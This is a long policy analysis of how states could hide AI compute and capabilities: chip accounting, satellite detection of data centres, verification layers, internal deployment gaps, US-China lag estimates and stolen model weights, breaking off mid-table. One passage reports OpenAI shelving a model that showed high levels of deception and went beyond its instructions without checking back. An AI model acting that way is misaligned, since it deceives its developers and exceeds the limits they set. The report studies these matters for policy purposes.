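Instead of searching for sites, investigators can count the chips that factories have made and subtract the ones whose owners are known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, does this with Epoch AI's data. Manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies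 and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for.

They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A real cluster built from those chips would be far smaller, since the missing chips are probably scattered among many small buyers. But the limit may be too low, because chips with a known owner can still be at an unknown location. Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips. A state that can give orders to a well-known company could also use that company's chips instead of untraced ones.

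The count also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly as many as the total number of chips unaccounted for. If 5 per cent of all chips continue to go unaccounted for, the possible size of a hidden cluster will grow with the industry.

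Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than data centres. They doubt that anyone can reliably find every site that matters. Most data centres also contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would open to inspectors. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could watch so few suppliers closely, provided no state secretly builds its own supply chain.

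Smuggling is the obvious gap in the accounts. American prosecutors have charged people with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China, but the total volume of the trade is largely guesswork. Epoch AI has calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The case is hypothetical, but it suggests that smuggling cannot close the gap between the two countries' industries. A secret project does not have to match a whole industry, however, and a far smaller quantity would be enough to supply one site.

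Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. While chips are scarce in China, a secret project there would have to take them from companies that badly want them, and those companies might complain to people who would spread the word.

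### Looking for the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure for the smallest data centre that satellites can find from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed every site below that. But the sample included only four sites below 10 MW, the largest with a capacity of 3.2 MW. Because it had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could be well under 10 MW.

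Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in that range. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

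The limit also depends on the chips. Horinger, with its Huawei chips, uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, twice the figure Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A 10 MW site equipped like Horinger would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, so China's less efficient chips make its sites easier to detect. More efficient chips make sites harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, and at that rate 10 MW would run about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years instead of 10,000.

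All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to do so, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that these numbers have little support. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say they have not investigated deliberate concealment enough. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles to inspection, and do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

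Saying that a secret site "cannot be ruled out" describes the limits of the search tools and gives no reason to think the site exists. American analysts made roughly this mistake over Iraq, when they went from being unable to rule out hidden weapons programs to concluding that Iraq had them.

### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a state did hide a site at the top of the range, with 100,000 H100s. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the power such a cluster needs at about 150 MW. Each H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the site gets 40 per cent of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

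100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) takes the same figure from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent estimate. In 90 days, the hidden site could perform about 60 per cent of the operations used to train Grok 4, and it could perform all of them in under five months.

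That comparison overstates how close the site would come to the frontier, because Grok 4 is no longer a recent model. Developers often keep their training compute private, and published estimates lag. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. One year of such growth after Grok 4 would give a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times what the hidden site could perform in 90 days. Epoch AI also estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the hidden site would have less than a tenth of its computing power.

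The state could run the site for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A full year would give the site about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, but its chips would be unavailable for other work while the designers' methods went out of date. A developer also needs computing power for experiments before it commits to a final run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) lists more and bigger experiments among the main benefits of a large site.

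The hidden site could still perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, the scale of training that leading models have reached since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It could also adapt an existing model to military or intelligence work and run many copies of it. A state that had stolen a frontier model's weights could skip most of the training.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of initial training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI broke with that trend. A developer with better methods can build a better model than one with more chips. So a state that knew the exact size of its rival's hidden site could still misjudge the quality of the model inside, much as American officers could learn little about Japanese torpedoes from the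 number of torpedo tubes.

### When less compute is enough

Training methods keep improving, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three annually. The table applies that rate, and the 1.6-fold yearly gain in computing power per watt, to a 90-day run that would match Grok 4.

| Years after Grok 4 | H100-equivalents needed | Power needed |
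|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 240 MW |
| 1 | 54,000 | 51 MW |
| 2 | 18,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 6,000 | 2 MW |

If these rates hold, a site able to train a model as good as Grok 4 will shrink to about the satellite limit by mid-2027, and well below it a year later. The site would shrink more slowly if a state had only older chips, which would give its rivals more time. With H100s throughout, it would still need 27 MW after two years and 9 MW after three. The rates are uncertain, and Scher and Thiergart warn that methods could improve faster if AI takes over part of the research.

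Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres. Google had done this for its Gemini models by 2024. Scher and Thiergart expect states to be able to do the same with many smaller sites at a tolerable extra cost. Monitors who looked only for giant buildings would then miss important projects, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips.

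The danger from a small hidden site depends on what the other side is doing. In an open race, the leader can use the same improved methods on far more chips. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect, and it means that the hidden site would probably stay behind the frontier even as its models improved. If a treaty stopped large training runs, the parties that complied would stop advancing, and the hidden site could overtake them. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s could exceed that limit in a month. A site that size needs only 1 to 1.5 MW, far below the 10 MW above which Clymer's classifier found every site. A state that is far ahead could therefore tolerate these detection limits, but they could cause a strict treaty to fail.

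### Insiders, power records and inspections

A fuller set of detection methods appears in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle reveal a violation without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
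- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work, including human spies and intercepted communications

Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures and public records only as a supplement because they consider them less robust. The first three layers still need years of research, and a determined state could probably get around them today. They also work best on chips that inspectors can reach. The other three layers could start with little preparation and are more promising for a site that a state has never declared, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, which fits the Soviet experience with Biopreparat.

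Spying has become harder. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* describes how cameras, face recognition and biometric passports make it difficult for intelligence officers to travel under false names or meet sources. In 2018 a senior CIA technology officer said that surveillance in many places was so good that local services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers. CSIS argues that public and commercial data can make up for some of the lost intelligence but cannot replace secret collection. Commercial data seem a poor substitute at AI sites, because they are much better at finding large buildings than at revealing what people do inside them.

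A data centre's heavy, steady load stands out in an electricity company's records, but so do the loads of cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A foreign government is also unlikely to get these records from a state that is hiding the site, except by espionage.

Inspections could settle many doubts at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately, without new technology, by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips could later report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that proves a chip's identity. Both methods start from a list of known chips, so their value depends on how complete that list is.

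Underwater sites are a useful test of detection because they are so hard to observe. Teague and colleagues conclude that heat-sensing satellites would probably miss a large cluster on the seabed unless the water was shallow or calm. Underwater microphones might have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, often inside the other state's territorial waters, and the hum they picked up could also come from a wind farm or an oil platform. Construction would be much more conspicuous, because only a few dozen shipyards could make the hulls and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay the power cables.

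Maintenance would also reveal an underwater site. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Ships would have to keep returning so that people could fix the failures that software cannot work around. Teague and colleagues judge underwater sites a much less likely choice than hidden ones on land. Monitors have their best chance of detecting any hidden site while it is being built, and a search that begins after a treaty takes effect may already be too late.

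### Documented and suspected state programmes

The best-documented secret state programme in this field is China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines. AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits using light of very short wavelength. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and Western governments have kept them out of China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype could generate the ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip.

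The secrecy resembled Biopreparat's. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names even with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers in companies and institutes and kept its teams isolated from one another. Networks of intermediaries sometimes disguised who was buying the parts. No satellite had identified the machine, and the project became public when several people with knowledge of it talked to reporters, about ten months after the machine was ready.

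Reuters relied on anonymous sources for the details, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) retold the story without independent confirmation. But in October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed the main point, that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up publicly displayed an EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was similarly sceptical. The start-up's display was not the Shenzhen machine, so it may not be China's best.

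It is uncertain when the project will succeed. The government aimed to make working chips with the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, and adding 18 years to the date of the Chinese prototype would give 2043. The CIA used this method for the Soviet bomb, and it has the same weakness here, since it ignores that Chinese engineers know EUV works, have former ASML staff to guide them and can take apart older ASML machines.

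Building a prototype does not show that China can manufacture in quantity. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion lithography machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, in 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. A government that feared a secret Chinese chip supply because of the prototype would repeat the mistake Americans made after Sputnik, when they took one successful rocket for a missile force. The prototype does mean, however, that monitors cannot rely on ASML's monopoly indefinitely.

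China's data centres are much less secret. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes a national computing programme with published targets. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counts more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. It also finds that 88 of the 856 organisations involved have documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. That is good evidence of military interest, but it does not show what any particular site does. "Ties" is a broad term, and Strider sells this kind of intelligence to clients.

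By the summer of 2026, more than a year before DeepSeek's new data centre could begin partial operation, people familiar with the project had leaked its planned size of about 1,000 MW, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a U.S. commission that advises Congress on China publicly called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches human abilities. It also reports that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up in five months. OpenAI was right about the timing, but it had expected the first rival to catch up to be American.

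None of this reporting documents a government secretly training a frontier model. The absence of reports is fairly strong evidence that no such project exists at a site as large as Colossus 2, because construction on that scale is visible from space and involves thousands of people. It is very weak evidence against a project at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

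## AI capabilities that developers have not disclosed

Satellite images can show a data centre but not how capable the models inside are. Outsiders mostly judge an AI developer by the models it has released, which may not be its best. A developer's undisclosed capability is the difference between the best model it has and the best it has shown. Some gap is normal, because companies don't release models as soon as they finish training them. A rival government would want to know how big the gap is and how long it lasts.

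Much of the gap between actual and disclosed capabilities comes from internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation before or without public release. Even a released model can be more capable inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often use versions that comply with any request. Developers may also let a model change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's copy can do.

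Developers can disclose a model's capabilities before they release it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large jump in hacking ability. Foreign intelligence services could learn about that jump from the published results.

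### Why the best model may stay inside

Testing alone can take months. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). If the tests go badly, the developer may delay the release further or abandon the model.

Developers also withhold models to protect their business. A release shows competitors what is possible and makes it easier for them to use distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. One researcher told Field and colleagues that a company might train a large model, keep it private, and sell only cheaper models distilled from it. Such a company could release a new product every month without revealing its best model.

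A model that is good at AI research may also be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product. Chips cannot serve customers and run experiments at the same time. Another of the researchers suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling that computing power would be the better choice only if customers paid more than $1 million for it.

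In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the developer that is already ahead to have an advantage, because it can use its best model to build a better one. It also has a growing reason to restrict outsiders' access to its models. They think some systems may only ever be used inside the company, in which case outsiders would see only the products those systems helped to build.

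### A shelved model and a redacted assessment

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

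*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected successor to GPT-6 Astra as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it probably had a model that was better at some tasks than anything it sold.

It is less clear how much that was worth. A model that deceives its own developers is hard to use for anything important, and Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too. An outsider who assumed GPT-6.1 Astra was fully usable would probably have overrated OpenAI. But a government in a crisis might accept an unreliable model that a company would not sell. The gap may also have been short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

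From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and let METR interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research.

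Messier work may not have sped up as much as well-specified tasks, which are ones that a computer can grade. METR's staff disagreed to some extent. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it for themselves. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to give its broad conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents.

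Anthropic's reason is sensible, and states hide weapons that rivals could copy for the same reason. But secrecy can greatly affect outside estimates even if nobody lies. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models and shared a fuller private version with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. According to the public version, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

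The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A foreign analyst working only from the August report would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

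### Whether developers will hold more back

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from universities and the leading AI companies. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company and what governments did.

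A higher number, 17 of the 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for themselves, according to the study's summary. This prediction is looser, so more people could agree with it. Neither figure represents the whole field, and the reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. The interviewers invited 182 people, and found many of the participants by searching for work on self-improving AI or asking earlier participants for names.

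| Reason | Points towards | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Withholding | 12 |
| Too little compute to serve customers and do research | Withholding | 10 |
| Stopping the capability from spreading | Withholding | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |

A start-up founder argued most forcefully for releasing models, saying that leading companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue grow. Holding back a model is expensive when competitors are selling theirs.

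Commercial pressure gives a company a strong reason to release something, but not its best model. The company can satisfy customers with a model slightly better than its competitors' and keep a much better one for its own research. The further ahead it is, the more it can hold back. Commercial pressure should therefore keep the gap between released and internal models small at companies struggling to keep up, but limit it less at the leader, the company a rival state most needs to assess.

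Government intervention could end a company's secrecy or prolong it. One participant thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself, but an interested government might prefer to keep the model secret from other countries. Field and colleagues note that by "internal" the participants generally meant withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. A company's own government might therefore know about a model that would surprise other governments.

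### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly cover developers' internal use of their AI models. The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice cover it less directly. Kwon and Casper analysed the rules in all three jurisdictions as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | What large developers must do about internal models | What is missing |
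|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Send the state a confidential risk summary every quarter, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers who work on safety risks | A register of the developers it covers, a definition of "extensive" internal use, independent checks |
| RAISE Act | Send the same kind of summary, report critical incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | Whistleblower protection, a definition of "extensive" internal use, independent checks |
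| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, report serious incidents even if the model never goes on sale | Detailed reports on models that never reach the market, outside checks on when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment |

Officials in California and New York get their most regular information about internal models from the quarterly summaries. But these summarize the developer's own risk assessment without the test results behind it, and the officials have no independent way to check them. Both states require public transparency reports only when a developer makes a model available to someone else.

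The timing of reports is another weakness. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February on its own code and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company regards each change as minor, it does not have to report anything until the next summary is due.

It is unclear what the EU requires developers to report about internal models. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act should treat most models that a company builds into its internal systems as if they were on the market. They also write that regulators will not receive detailed reports on purely internal models, because the duty to report begins when a model goes on the market. These readings are difficult to reconcile, because if an internal model counts as being on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. They acknowledge that key boundaries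 in the Act remain untested.

Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, and Charnock and colleagues think the rules should. They want companies to describe how much their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, and what share of the computing power for running models goes to internal use. Both disclosures would help anyone trying to estimate the hidden gap. But if the computing share were public, competitors who saw a company moving its chips to internal research might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

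These safety laws do little to prevent strategic surprise between countries. California can pass its reports to the federal government, so American officials could learn something about American companies, but foreign governments get only what is public. A model that a Chinese company used only in its own offices in China would appear to fall outside all three sets of rules.

### Leaks and staff who move

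Employees may still reveal capabilities that the law does not require developers to disclose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it. Biopreparat protected its secrets by not officially telling most of its staff what they were working on. An AI company has trouble doing the same, because a model that speeds up research is useful only if many researchers use it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, according to Charnock and colleagues, and everyone who used it could see roughly what it could do.

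Field and colleagues list leaks and a culture of boasting among the pressures that spread capabilities. These pressures are probably better at revealing that a strong model exists than how strong it is. An engineer can tell a reporter that a model is impressive, but a rival's analysts would want test results, and an engineer who passed those on would take a much bigger risk. The METR assessment similarly gave the public a headline number and little of the evidence behind it.

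Employees who change jobs take methods with them, which should narrow the gaps between companies that hire from each other. Methods spread less easily this way between the United States and China, although former ASML engineers helped build a Chinese lithography prototype. A secret government project could also restrict where its staff travel and work next in ways that a company could not.

The known delays in disclosing AI models lasted months, with GPT-4's at about six. This record is biased because it includes hidden models only after they have been released, announced or leaked. It is good evidence that companies struggle to hide a model they are about to sell, but much weaker evidence about whether they can hide one they never intended to sell.

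### How trackers measure the gap between the United States and China

Most published figures for China's lag in AI compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed models are American.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Both figures come from scores compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts the same company's scores into months by taking an open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, finding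 the first closed model with the same score, and counting the time between the two. For example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 and came 3.4 months after it.

In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compared models on an index of hacking and security skills. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The method is much the same as for the general scores, so the longer lag mainly reflects the narrower set of skills.

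In the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The measured gap can depend even more on the choice of test than on the skill being tested. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public questions, intentionally or not.

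| Comparison | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

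All these figures compare released models, because a tracker cannot test a model it does not have. They therefore measure the time between two releases, which is not the same as the time between the two developers' reaching the same ability. Each developer waits for a while between having a model and releasing it, so

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose published scores put Chinese models three months behind American ones. If American companies hold their models for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and Chinese companies hold theirs for one month, the true lag is eight months. If American companies wait one month and Chinese companies wait six, China is two months ahead. Analysts cannot tell from the published scores which of these is the case.

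The first case seems closer to the truth for companies. American developers are ahead, so they can more easily hold models back. Chinese developers have fewer chips, but they can still win users by publishing their weights. The formula assumes that both sides eventually release the model, however, so it would leave out a model that a government trained for its own use.

When progress speeds up, the leader can also pull further ahead in ability while the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the average lag of four months in 2026 equaled eight points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That implies the frontier was gaining roughly two points a month. If the pace doubled, a four-month lag would equal 16 points. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because METR found a doubling at only one company and on certain tasks.

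### The reaction to GLM-5.2

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 started an argument about what these measurements leave out. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes the model as matching systems like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself. In the British institute's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder, it only matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months.

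These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also left out two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the time, the Trump administration was still debating how to release them because of concerns about safety and national security. Anyone who concluded from GLM-5.2 that China had caught up was not comparing it with the best American models.

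Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, applied the same reasoning to China. He told Axios that China might well have very good models that it kept private, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume theirs were the best. Public releases cannot rule this out, but Stamos offered no evidence that such models exist, and they would have been possible whether or not Z.ai had released anything. GLM-5.2 showed that one Chinese company could get within a few months of the best American products and was willing to give the result away, which, if anything, suggests that Z.ai was not hiding much.

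Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, made the main counterargument, telling Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. A shortage of chips makes a large hidden lead less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a secret model that is about as good as the public ones or built for a narrow purpose such as hacking.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the limits of attention

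DeepSeek's R1 model shocked policymakers but few specialists in January 2025, although the company had hidden little. DeepSeek had described many of its methods in open papers during 2024. Officials had not followed that work, much as the American public had missed Soviet announcements about a satellite before Sputnik.

The standard measurement of China's lag would not have helped officials much in anticipating DeepSeek's R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap on record at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, only a month later. Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks, but R1 was also a new type of model for DeepSeek, trained to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. An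 official who looked up China's lag at Christmas would have had a badly outdated figure by the end of January. Someone following the research papers had a better chance of seeing that DeepSeek was working on reasoning.

This kind of surprise is easy to prevent as long as Chinese developers keep publishing. If they stopped, specialists and trackers would have no new Chinese papers or models to examine. The measured gap between American and Chinese AI would then widen, because American releases would continue while the best Chinese model on record got older. A government that relied on the published figures could conclude that China was falling behind just as China began to hide its progress.

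## Stolen model weights and copied capabilities

A state that is behind in AI can also catch up by stealing or copying its rival's model. If it steals the weights, it gets in a day what its researchers might have needed a year to build. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is slower and copies only some of the other model's capabilities. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale. No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

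### What a thief gets

The largest models' weights take up terabytes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Reuters, 2026), or about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), copying a file of that size would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access to it. The owner still has the original and its service runs as before, so the owner may never notice the theft.

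Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough compute to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

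| Asset | Does a thief who has the weights have it? |
|---|---|
| The model's present abilities | Yes, without the owner's restrictions or monitoring |
| The data used to train it | No |
| The methods for building the next model | Only in part |
| Compute to run many copies | Only what the thief already had |

A thief's supply of chips (last row) limits what it can do with the model. With a tenth of the owner's chips, it can run about a tenth as many copies. That might be plenty for planning a cyber attack, and a hidden data centre could hold the chips needed. But having a tenth as many copies would be a serious handicap if both sides were using thousands of them to do AI research.

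Methods are harder than weights to steal all at once, but also harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. At the usual pace of improvement, stealing a year's worth of new methods would help a thief about as much as having three times as many chips. Weights reveal only some of these methods.

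Soviet spies obtained the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished weapon, because a thief with suitable chips can start using the model almost at once.

### A 12-month lead that disappears in a day

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival, meaning that the rival is now where the developer was a year ago. If the rival's research went 25 per cent faster than the developer's, the rival would gain three months each year and catch up after four years. If the rival instead stole the developer's best model, the lead would fall to near zero that day, leaving only the time the rival needed to get the model running.

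The lead then starts to reopen, because the owner can build the next model and the thief may struggle to. If the thief's research advances at a fraction *p* of the owner's pace, then after *t* months

lead = *t* × (1 − *p*)

The thief's pace depends mainly on its compute and know-how. The values of *p* below are made up.

| Thief's position | *p* | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Time until the lead is 12 months again |
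|---|---|---|---|---|
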